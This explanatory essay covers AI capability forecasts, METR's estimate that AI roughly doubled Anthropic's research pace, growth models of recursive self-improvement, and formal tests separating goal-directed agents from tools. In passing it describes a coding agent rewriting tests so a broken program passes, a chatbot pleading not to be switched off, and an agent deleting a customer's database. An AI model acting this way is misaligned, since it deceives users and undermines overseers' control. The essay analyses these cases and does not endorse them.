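Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) presents the fast-progress scenario as a reasonably compelling possibility, not a central forecast. The scenario assumed that a large increase in reinforcement learning would produce a jump. Instead, the doubling time shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 days in 2025.

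The two forecasts from 2026 are more revealing because the same person made both. In January, Cotra (2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*) started from a horizon of about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up, and gave a 60% chance of a result between about 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra judged the forecast much too low and guessed more than 100 hours.

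So far, the January forecast has done better. The comparison is not quite fair to the March guess, which was about tasks like those in METR's older collection, while the 27 hours come from harder ones. But Opus 4.6's very wide interval was a good reason not to change a forecast fourfold because of one model. Overall, the record favours exponential growth at a faster rate than the trend since 2019, though it cannot show how long that growth will last. It also counts against an early plateau and the most explosive forecasts.

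Cotra also doubts that the horizon will remain meaningful for much longer tasks. Few projects are year-long tasks in the way that fixing a bug is a one-hour task, because a team can divide most long projects into parts lasting a few weeks. An agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore contribute to projects of any size, if other agents divided up the work. The measured horizon could then rise sharply after a modest improvement. Cotra expects this to work only partly, since dividing a large project well is itself a long task.

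### Odds, prices and productivity

Some measures, such as the odds of success, have a true zero, so it makes sense to ask whether they grow exponentially. A model that gets half of a test's questions right has odds of 1 to 1, twice the odds of a model that gets a third right (1 to 2). As with chess ratings, linear growth on the ECI means exponential growth in odds. At 15.5 points a year, the odds of success multiply each year by about 1.9 on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and by about 13 on one with a slope of 4.

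Both are exponential, but their rates differ greatly, because the odds of one contestant beating another depend on the contest as well as on the two contestants. Lewis gives the example of two job applicants, one 10% more productive than the other. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always choose the better applicant, while one who can detect only differences of 50% will often choose the other, so the better applicant's odds are much higher with the first employer. Odds therefore measure how reliably one model beats another, which can be very different from how much more useful it is.

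Prices come closer to measuring what people care about. What customers will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, whatever "capability" means, and Lewis considers economic indicators the least bad summary of progress. AI companies' revenue and investment have grown roughly exponentially, but effects on employment are still hard to see. Revenue also rises when more customers adopt a model that has not improved. Extrapolating revenue is no safer than extrapolating the other measures. One reply to the essay notes that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

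Productivity is most directly connected to usefulness, but researchers have few measurements of it. In 2025 and early 2026, horizons rose from about one hour to about five. Over the same period, METR's estimates of AI's effect on software developers' speed, which carry many caveats, went from a 20% slowdown to a speed-up of about 20%. A fivefold increase in the horizon thus accompanied an increase of about 50% in developers' speed relative to working without AI.

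A newer experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), found a larger effect. Researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out four months later. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model-training program. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. At METR's latest growth rate, horizons would have risen about 2.2-fold in those four months, so the two measures nearly agree. However, this was a pilot with a single task, and models are strongest at tasks that, like this one, are easy to check automatically.

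Results from ordinary office work are less impressive. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A pass mark like this is weak evidence about the shape of growth, because models that improve steadily can cross it suddenly.

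AI companies hold the most detailed data on productivity, and outsiders cannot check most of it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organizations, who could see that evidence, were still very uncertain about how to interpret it.

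## Does AI that helps to build AI change the rate?

Developers increasingly use AI models to write code, run experiments and look for ways to improve the next generation of models. Better models can therefore speed up the research that leads to better ones. The end point of this trend would be recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. No system can do that yet, but partial help could already change the pace of progress.

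When AI helps to build AI, growth keeps speeding up only if the models improve faster than the research gets harder. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each generation of models has harder research to do than the last.

### A simple model of the loop

Economists often describe technological progress with a formula of this kind:

g = θ R^λ S^(−β)

- S is the quality of the software, for instance its algorithmic efficiency.
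- g is the growth rate of S.
- R is research effort.
- θ is a constant.
- λ determines how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, it adds only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β determines how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by 29% unless effort rises.

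*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, 2020) measured the effect behind β and found that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Over that period the density of chips doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled about four times. By these figures, β is about 0.2 for chips if λ is 1.

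While people do all the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Growth then settles at the rate where extra effort exactly offsets the rising difficulty:

λ × (doublings of R per year) = β × (doublings of S per year)

This is how a workforce that grows exponentially can produce a steady pace instead of a rising one.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software improves so that each AI researcher needs half as much compute, the same chips can run twice as many of them, and R rises in proportion to S. Writing R = kS, where k is a constant, turns the formula into

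g = θ k^λ S^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as S rises. If they are equal, growth stays exponential, and if λ is smaller, it slows down. The table shows how long each doubling of S takes when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling of S | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 24 |
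| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 34 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 48 |

With β at 0.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 41 months. This growth is hyperbolic, and the formula must break down before S becomes infinite. But it could hold long enough for a great deal of progress to happen in a few months.

### Estimating λ and β from history

Nobody has observed the complete loop, so researchers estimate the ratio of λ to β from the period when people did the research. The ratio equals the doublings of software quality per year divided by the doublings of research effort per year, by the steady-growth equation. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes essentially this comparison, estimating that language models' efficiency doubles about every six months and measuring research effort by the number of researchers in the field.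 Software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which implies that λ exceeds β. Forethought therefore considers it plausible that AI progress would keep accelerating after full automation, even if the stock of chips stopped growing.

The efficiency estimates are very uncertain, as the evidence on better methods showed. A bigger problem is that researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and compute has grown much faster than staff. Suppose software quality and compute for experiments each double twice a year, while the number of researchers grows by 50% a year, or about 0.6 doublings. If only researchers count as effort, the ratio of λ to β is 3.4, well above the 1 needed for acceleration.

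The answer changes if people and compute matter equally, so that effort is the square root of their product. Effort then doubles about 1.3 times a year, and the ratio of λ to β falls to about 1.5. Acceleration also requires a higher ratio, above 2, because doubling the number of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips raises effort by only 41%. Since 1.5 is below that threshold, the historical data now imply a slowdown.

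### The compute bottleneck

How much the shortage of compute matters depends on how well extra labour can make up for it. More labour might help a laboratory choose better experiments or learn as much from smaller ones. The next table shows research effort under three assumptions, with compute for experiments held constant.

| Research labour | Effort if labour can't replace compute | Effort if it can, up to a limit of 5 | Effort if it can, without limit |
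|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.8 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5.0 | 32 |

(The column with a limit uses the formula 1/(0.8/L + 0.2), where L is labour, and the last column uses the square root of L.)

The last two columns are nearly the same at ten times the labour but differ more than sixfold at a thousand times. A laboratory could therefore speed up considerably and still not know whether it will later reach a limit.

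Past data have not settled which assumption is right. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour and compute can replace each other. The two versions of its model gave different results.

Forethought accepts that experiments and the months it takes to train each new model would slow an acceleration. Its main reply is that better algorithms also let experiments and training runs use less computing power, so a laboratory could run more of them on the same chips. This helps less if the experiments have to grow along with the models. Some of the most valuable methods seem to work only in large networks, so they have to be tested at that scale.

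### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is already changing the pace comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

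METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the slope of the trend after October 2025 with the slope from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace after October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the AECI | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same index | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
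| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of models. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and most alternatives fit about equally well. The team was also not unanimous about the overall judgement.

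Unlike outsiders, METR could include unreleased models, dated by when most employees got access to them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The internal models also weaken an argument one could make from public models alone, that Anthropic's progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace.

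It is harder to rule out that Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Part of the doubling could also come from reinforcement learning, a one-time gain that, according to nostalgebraist, reached Anthropic later than OpenAI.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026. At that share, a doubled pace would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the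 biggest factor.

Outsiders can check little of this reasoning because the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of the models' development and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that publishing such information could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

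The figure of two matters for Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the test as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In a report in August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

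### How much of the research does Claude lead?

Anthropic also publishes a direct measure of how much research its models do. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, then grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role on a scale devised by Epoch AI.

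The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

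The rise is probably too large for errors in individual ratings to explain all of it. Still, a Claude model produced the ratings, and the share of tasks doesn't measure the share of progress, because writing a test program and choosing the design of the next model may each be one category but don't matter equally. According to METR, AI still needed people's help to contribute much to the most important stages of model training, though staff saw early signs that this could change.

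A share of the work is also a poor measure of speed. If the 26% were a share of working time and Claude reduced that time to zero, the whole job would still take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Any larger gain has to come from the tasks people still lead. This is common in automation, where the steps that remain slow increasingly determine the total time.

Other internal figures suggest a larger gain. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that researchers' effective output more than doubled under all the standard economic models considered, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. In informal emoji polls, staff put the speed-up from the best internal model at about 12-fold on average. METR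 treats these polls as very loose evidence.

### Why a twelvefold speed-up might only double progress

The polls and METR's estimate are compatible because researchers' labour is only one input to progress. Cotra works backwards from the doubling. If compute and better methods each contributed half of the old pace, and compute keeps contributing the same amount, methods must contribute three times as much as before to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

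Better methods depend in turn on both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute has not sped up, labour must rise by the square of the increase in methods, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold, because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. She says the true figure could be much higher or lower. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling. If hiring or a slow earlier period explains part of it, the required speed-up shrinks quickly.

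Cotra sees these numbers as a reason to expect much faster progress soon. A tenfold gain in labour would be large for a fairly modest improvement in the models, and further improvements could bring further gains. If the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

### Which parts of the loop does the evidence support?

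Tom Davidson draws a more cautious conclusion from the same assessment. He treats the arrival of full automation and any acceleration after it as separate questions. The new evidence strongly suggests that full automation will come sooner, since AI is already better at research than Davidson had realised and is improving faster. Whether progress would then keep speeding up depends on every step in the process by which AI helps to build better AI.

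| Link in the loop | Davidson's view after METR's assessment |
|---|---|
| Better models provide more research labour | Much stronger than expected |
| More labour increases total research effort | Stronger than expected, but compute could still become a bottleneck |
| More research effort produces better models | A little stronger than expected |

In the growth model, if labour rises as S^a and effort rises as labour to the power b, growth accelerates only when a × b × λ is larger than β. The strong evidence is about a. A large a can make up for a small b, but not if b falls towards zero once labour has outgrown the available compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but the details behind that finding are redacted.

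A doubled pace could also fade. Suppose research effort doubles every year and software quality quadruples, with λ at 1 and β at 0.5. An AI tool then doubles the effort overnight but never improves. Progress at first doubles too, but it uses up ideas faster, and its pace declines:

| Time since the tool arrived | Pace relative to the old one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0× |
| 1 year | 1.33× |
| 2 years | 1.14× |
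| 3 years | 1.07× |

λ exceeds β in this example, so a complete loop would accelerate. The pace fades because a tool that stops improving does not close the loop. Just to hold the doubled pace, effort would have to quadruple every year instead of doubling, so AI's contribution would have to double every year. To raise the pace further, it would have to grow faster still.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a reason why the contribution might stop growing. They compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. A robot that reaches only the lower branches soon clears them and leaves the higher fruit to people. More robots of the same height would not help, but taller ones would. Making agents better at research therefore matters more to the loop than making them cheaper to run.

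METR compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace after it. Two averages can show that the pace rose, but not whether the boost is fading or compounding. Anthropic's compute also grew about fourfold a year throughout, so the company's record cannot show whether software progress could sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips. Better evidence would be a pace that kept rising over several more periods while compute grew no faster than before.

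Davidson thinks the question is still open, but expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, even without continuing acceleration. The ECI has recently risen about 15 points a year, so it would then rise 30 to 45 points a year, still linearly. If five points still corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, horizons would grow between 64-fold and 512-fold a year instead of eightfold.

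## What separates an agent with goals from a tool?

An AI system that could design its own successor without human help would be doing the work of a whole laboratory, but it would not necessarily have goals, as the people in a laboratory do. A map application, for example, plans routes better than any person but does not have the goal of getting anyone to a destination. Researchers have argued since at least 2012 about whether far more capable systems would also lack goals, and have proposed several formal tests for telling agents from tools.

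### Tools, agents and services

The distinction became influential through Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a charity that expected powerful AI to pursue a fixed goal and wanted to make that goal safe. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores routes by factors such as distance and traffic, then displays the best one. The user can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings, and the software has no goal that would be served by tricking anyone into accepting the route.

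Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that differ only in their last step. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then shows the user the result and the reasoning behind it, while an agent carries out the action. He thought it was a category error to describe a tool's program as "wanting" something. He also thought that very powerful AI would probably work as a tool by default, as nearly all software did.

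One objection was that a tool might need to act to collect data. Karnofsky replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more. Another objection was that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He accepted that they might, but thought the remedy was security against reckless developers, who would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of safe goals.

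Present systems partly fit this description. In a chat window, a language model writes a command and a person decides whether to run it, while in a coding agent the scaffold runs it automatically. Execution is therefore a separate step that people can switch on or off, as Karnofsky expected, and many users switch it on. But unlike Google Maps, a language model does not choose a command by scoring a list of actions with a rule that a programmer wrote, so nobody can inspect its code to find out what, if anything, it maximises.

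Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push developers from tools towards agents, partly because waiting for human approval slows a system down. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. The better the software gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. The person may also stop improving the decisions. In chess games between teams that each paired a human with a computer, the humans at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders, but by about 2007 human errors decided more and more of the games.

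Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own experiments learns more from each one. For example, a medical trial that adapts to early results can often reach an answer with fewer patients than one with a fixed plan. The best agent is also at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always behave like a tool by doing nothing except answering questions.

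The proof assumes, as Gwern notes, that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also leaves out the harm an agent's mistakes can do, which is the main reason for preferring a tool. Gwern also uses "action" very broadly, to include how a neural network selects which parts of its input to weight most. This selection can make a system better at answering questions without giving it any aim in the outside world. The argument about speed is stronger because it doesn't depend on this broad usage.

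In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler accepts that people will build useful agents but denies that broad ability requires an agent with broad goals. He proposes a large collection of AI services that each perform a limited task, including developing new services. His main example is a translation system, which might benefit from superhuman knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry but would use it only to turn one text into another. Training the system for quality and efficiency would concentrate its computation on the translation and leave none for plans about anything else.

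On this view, customers pay for a translated text, a car journey or a spacecraft design, and a system with open-ended goals offers them little extra. Exceptions include an owner who wants a system to make as much money as possible by any means. Drexler says such systems would pose particularly difficult problems, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also warns that connected services could start to behave like an agent that nobody designed.

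Drexler expected developers to build broad systems by combining specialised components. Instead, the same language model now often translates, answers questions and writes software. The model could do much more than any one task requires, so the limits on each service come mostly from the request and the scaffold, the software around the model. This makes the limits easier to remove, but it doesn't refute Drexler, since the translation system he describes also contains more knowledge than it uses.

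### Autonomy, goal-directedness and goals of one's own

Three properties that can occur separately are often conflated in these arguments. Autonomy is acting for a long time without instruction. Goal-directedness is steering towards an outcome even when conditions change. A system has goals of its own if it pursues aims that its user did not supply.

| System | Autonomy | Goal-directedness | Goals of its own |
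|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Runs for years | Keeps a room warm in changing weather, but does nothing else | None, since the user sets the temperature |
| Chess program | Makes one move at a time | Strong on the board, whatever the opponent plays | None, since anyone who starts a game is asking it to play to win |
| Chatbot | Gives one reply at a time | Varies with the conversation | Disputed |
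| Coding agent | Works for minutes or days | Tries another repair if one fails | Disputed |

Autonomy is poor evidence of goal-directedness, because the thermostat has much more autonomy than the chess program but far less ability to reach its outcome by different routes.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests. The agent could repair the program, or it could rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes. Both approaches are goal-directed, but the user wanted a working program, so an agent that rewrites the tests is pursuing an aim the user did not intend. That aim could have come from reinforcement learning that rewarded passed tests. In this sense, a system can have a goal of its own even if the goal is modest and the system did not think it up.

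The word "agent" adds to the confusion. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that law and economics define agency differently from computer science. An estate agent acts for a client, and one who pursues their own aims at the client's expense is a bad agent. Many people who worry about AI agents fear this kind of failure.

Karnofsky's last step, carrying out the action, mainly concerns autonomy. Gwern gives good reasons to expect more autonomy and more goal-directedness, since customers want results even when conditions change. Neither implies that systems will have goals of their own. Customers have no reason to pay for aims they did not choose, so such aims would have to come from a side effect of training or from a developer's wishes.

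### Explaining behaviour by a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in describing a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires to the extent that doing so helps us predict what it does. When we take this "intentional stance", we predict that the system will do whatever its beliefs and desires make sensible, which we can test without looking inside it.

The intentional stance, which treats a thing as having goals, does not help with a falling stone. Assuming that the stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. Assuming that a strong chess program will try to win predicts a great deal about its play, while a description of its calculations would be too long to use. Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact for which the stance works at all. Describing its goal ("it keeps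 the room at 20 degrees") is about as simple as describing its mechanism ("it turns on the heating below 20 degrees").

Dennett's test counts a system as an agent if attributing goals to it is useful for predicting its behavior, but that usefulness depends on the observer. An engineer who can simulate a chess program exactly doesn't need to mention winning, while a beginner has no other way to predict the same program's moves. Usefulness also comes in degrees, which the test doesn't measure.

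Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the idea into a calculation. They compared two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. A device follows rules that connect inputs to outputs, and an agent chooses its outputs to achieve a goal. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, then

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

Here G is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals considered, and D is its probability averaged over all the devices considered. If G is nine times as large as D, the probability that the system is an agent is 90%.

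The team tested this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle were an agent, it would head for one of the balloons, with some errors, whereas a device would choose each move based on the kind of square in front of it and its last move. The next table shows some of the results converted into odds.

| Behaviour of the triangle | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
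|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a remote balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the balloon was so hard to reach that a simple device would be unlikely to get there. The method can therefore detect an incompetent agent. The last row is less reassuring, because the formula can only return one of two explanations and neither predicts random movement well.

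The result also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. In another run, the triangle seemed to head for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. When the team allowed for agents that change their goals, this path favoured the agent explanation by about 700 trillion to 1. When they assumed that an agent keeps one goal throughout, it favoured the device explanation by about a trillion to 1. Orseau and colleagues accept that their measure is subjective and describe it as a probability from a particular observer's point of view. To apply it to a chatbot, the observer would need a list of the chatbot's possible goals and a list of the mechanisms that could produce its replies, and nobody has either.

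### Changing what actions do

Behaviour alone can also mislead. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that a method based only on what a system does could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. They instead test whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, while a company that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

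In the simplest example, a mouse stands between two squares. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended 75% of the time and on the opposite side 25%. It gets the cheese 70% of the time if it tries to go right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30% of the time if it tries to go left.

If an experimenter then changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, going left becomes the better choice, with a 70% chance of success. If the mouse switches sides after it has had time to learn about the ice, its decisions depend on their consequences, and it counts as an agent under the test. Moving the cheese should have a similar effect. Kenton and colleagues describe a procedure that uses many such experiments to work out which parts of a system make decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve.

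A thermostat fails the test for being an agent because it would not adapt if its actions had different effects. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it adapts when actions have new effects, but the finished network usually is not, because its weights no longer change.

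Two chess programs of equal strength could be classified differently, one as an agent and the other as a tool. The first works out the consequences of each move from a stated set of rules, so it would play differently if someone changed the rules. The second is a network that has only learned which move to make in each position, so it would keep making the same moves.

Language models complicate this picture because they can adapt to what they read without any change to their weights. Suppose a project's notes explain that the usual test command now also sends the program to customers. A coding agent that reads the notes and finds another way to check its work has responded to a change in what its actions do, so it passes the test for agency without being retrained. It might still fail for a change that its training had not prepared it to notice or understand. Because the result can differ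 for each kind of change, deciding whether the system as a whole is an agent takes some judgement. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the test as a definition of "functional agency", but says that the conditions for agency in AI are generally much looser than those for people.

The result also depends on how the experimenter describes the situation. If the description leaves out the system's actual goal, the procedure labels an intermediate step as the goal. For a coding agent, it might identify passing tests as the goal because nobody included the user's satisfaction as a variable. The procedure also fails when two agents share exactly the same goal. In an example with a human and a robot helper, it assigned all the decisions to one agent. This seriously limits its use for finding out whether an assistant has goals apart from its user's.

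### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no, but goal-directedness seems to come in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure it by how much a goal helps to predict a system's choices, compared with the assumption that the system chooses at random. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is another way to make Dennett's idea precise:

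MEG = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( ln π′(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

- d is a choice the system makes, s is what it observes beforehand, and n is the number of options it has.
- π′ is a model of how a system with the goal in question would behave. It gives the probability of each choice in each situation.
- ln(1/n) is the logarithm of the probability that random guessing gives to the choice.
- Σ adds up the results for all the decisions, and E averages over what the system actually does.
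- "max" means that the measure uses whichever π′ predicts the system best.

The models π′ cover every level of skill. For each level of success a system could achieve, the formula uses the most random behaviour that achieves it, since anything less random would involve assumptions beyond the goal. (Entropy measures randomness, hence the name.) A system that pursues its goal badly can therefore still get a positive score.

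In a version of the mouse example without the ice, the mouse can see where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 80%, so the average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. The table applies the same calculation to other mice.

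| How often the mouse moves towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

On this measure, a mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that neither result is likely to be an accident, and add that a minus sign could distinguish the two. Doubling the value of the cheese leaves the score unchanged, and a system that cannot affect an outcome scores zero for that outcome.

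The maximum MEG score depends on how many options a system has. For one choice between two options, it is ln 2, or 0.69. For a chess move with 30 legal options, it is ln 30, or 3.4, and the scores of successive moves add up. A perfect chess program can therefore score hundreds of times as much in one game as a perfect mouse does in one run. The score measures evidence that behaviour is not random, and a long game provides more of it, so the difference does not mean that the program pursues its goal hundreds of times as strongly. Anyone who plotted MEG against capability would have to separate the effect of stronger goal pursuit from the effect of more decisions.

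One must also know which goal to test. If the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues search a set of candidates for the one that predicts behaviour best. The set must not be too broad because, as Karnofsky remarked about Google Maps, one can fit a goal to any set of actions. Even a rock could be said to have the goal of lying still. For a thermostat or a chess program, the candidates are fairly obvious. A chatbot might be trying to answer correctly, please the user, keep the conversation going or imitate a certain kind of writer, and all of these goals could predict the same polite reply.

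MEG also measures behaviour under one set of conditions, so it can give a high score to a system that would not adapt if its actions had different effects. For example, a chess network with fixed weights could score close to the maximum and still fail Kenton and colleagues' test. Doing well on both is therefore stronger evidence that a system is goal-directed than doing well on either alone. Neither method shows whether the goal belongs to the system or to its user.

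### The model, the character and the whole system

With a language model, it is also unclear what would have the goals. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) distinguishes between a simulator and the characters it produces, called simulacra. The simulator consists of a base model, a procedure that repeatedly picks a next token, and an interface. Because the model has learned to continue many kinds of text, it can continue a conversation as a patient teacher, a villain or a helpful assistant.

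On this view, it is a mistake to attribute beliefs or goals to the simulator. A chatbot that asks its user not to switch it off is producing a line that suits its character, much as an actor playing a dying king may beg for his life. The actor has a life outside the play and may have different wishes there, but the chatbot has nothing comparable, and the paper describes it as "role-play all the way down".

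The view explains why one model can express opposite aims in two conversations, and why its statements about its own wishes are weak evidence that it has any. It is less reassuring about what the model might do. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" once the role-play has real effects, for example through email. A coding agent playing a careless engineer can actually delete a customer's database.

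Dennett's account suggests that the character can have goals in the ordinary sense. If the best way to predict a conversation is to assume that the assistant is trying to solve the user's problem, then solving the problem is the assistant's goal, and there is no further fact about whether it "really" wants to. Someone who accepts this can still agree with Shanahan that the underlying model has no aims. The remaining disagreement is about whether having a goal requires more than behaving as if one had it. Shanahan's later paper *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) notes that the role-play framing at least lets people use human terms for a model's behaviour "with a degree of impunity".

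Another possibility is to attribute the goal to the model and scaffold together. A coding agent that works for several hours may reach the limit of how much text its model can read at once. The scaffold then has to save a plan and a list of unfinished tasks, and feed them back to the model later. If someone deleted the plan, the agent might stop pursuing its task, even though the model had not changed. If someone replaced the model with another of similar ability, the new one could pick up the plan and continue. Neither part maintains the goal alone, so it makes sense to say that the whole system has it. Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat similarly, since their verdict changes when they include the designers.

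A goal stored in a plan usually comes from the user, which makes it less worrying than one built into the weights. The role-play view dates from 2023, before developers used reinforcement learning on a large scale. Pretraining rewards a model for continuing any text well, whoever wrote it, so it gives little reason to expect one aim behind all the characters. Reinforcement learning rewards the same kinds of result across a huge number of tasks, so it could produce a tendency that persists whichever character the model plays.

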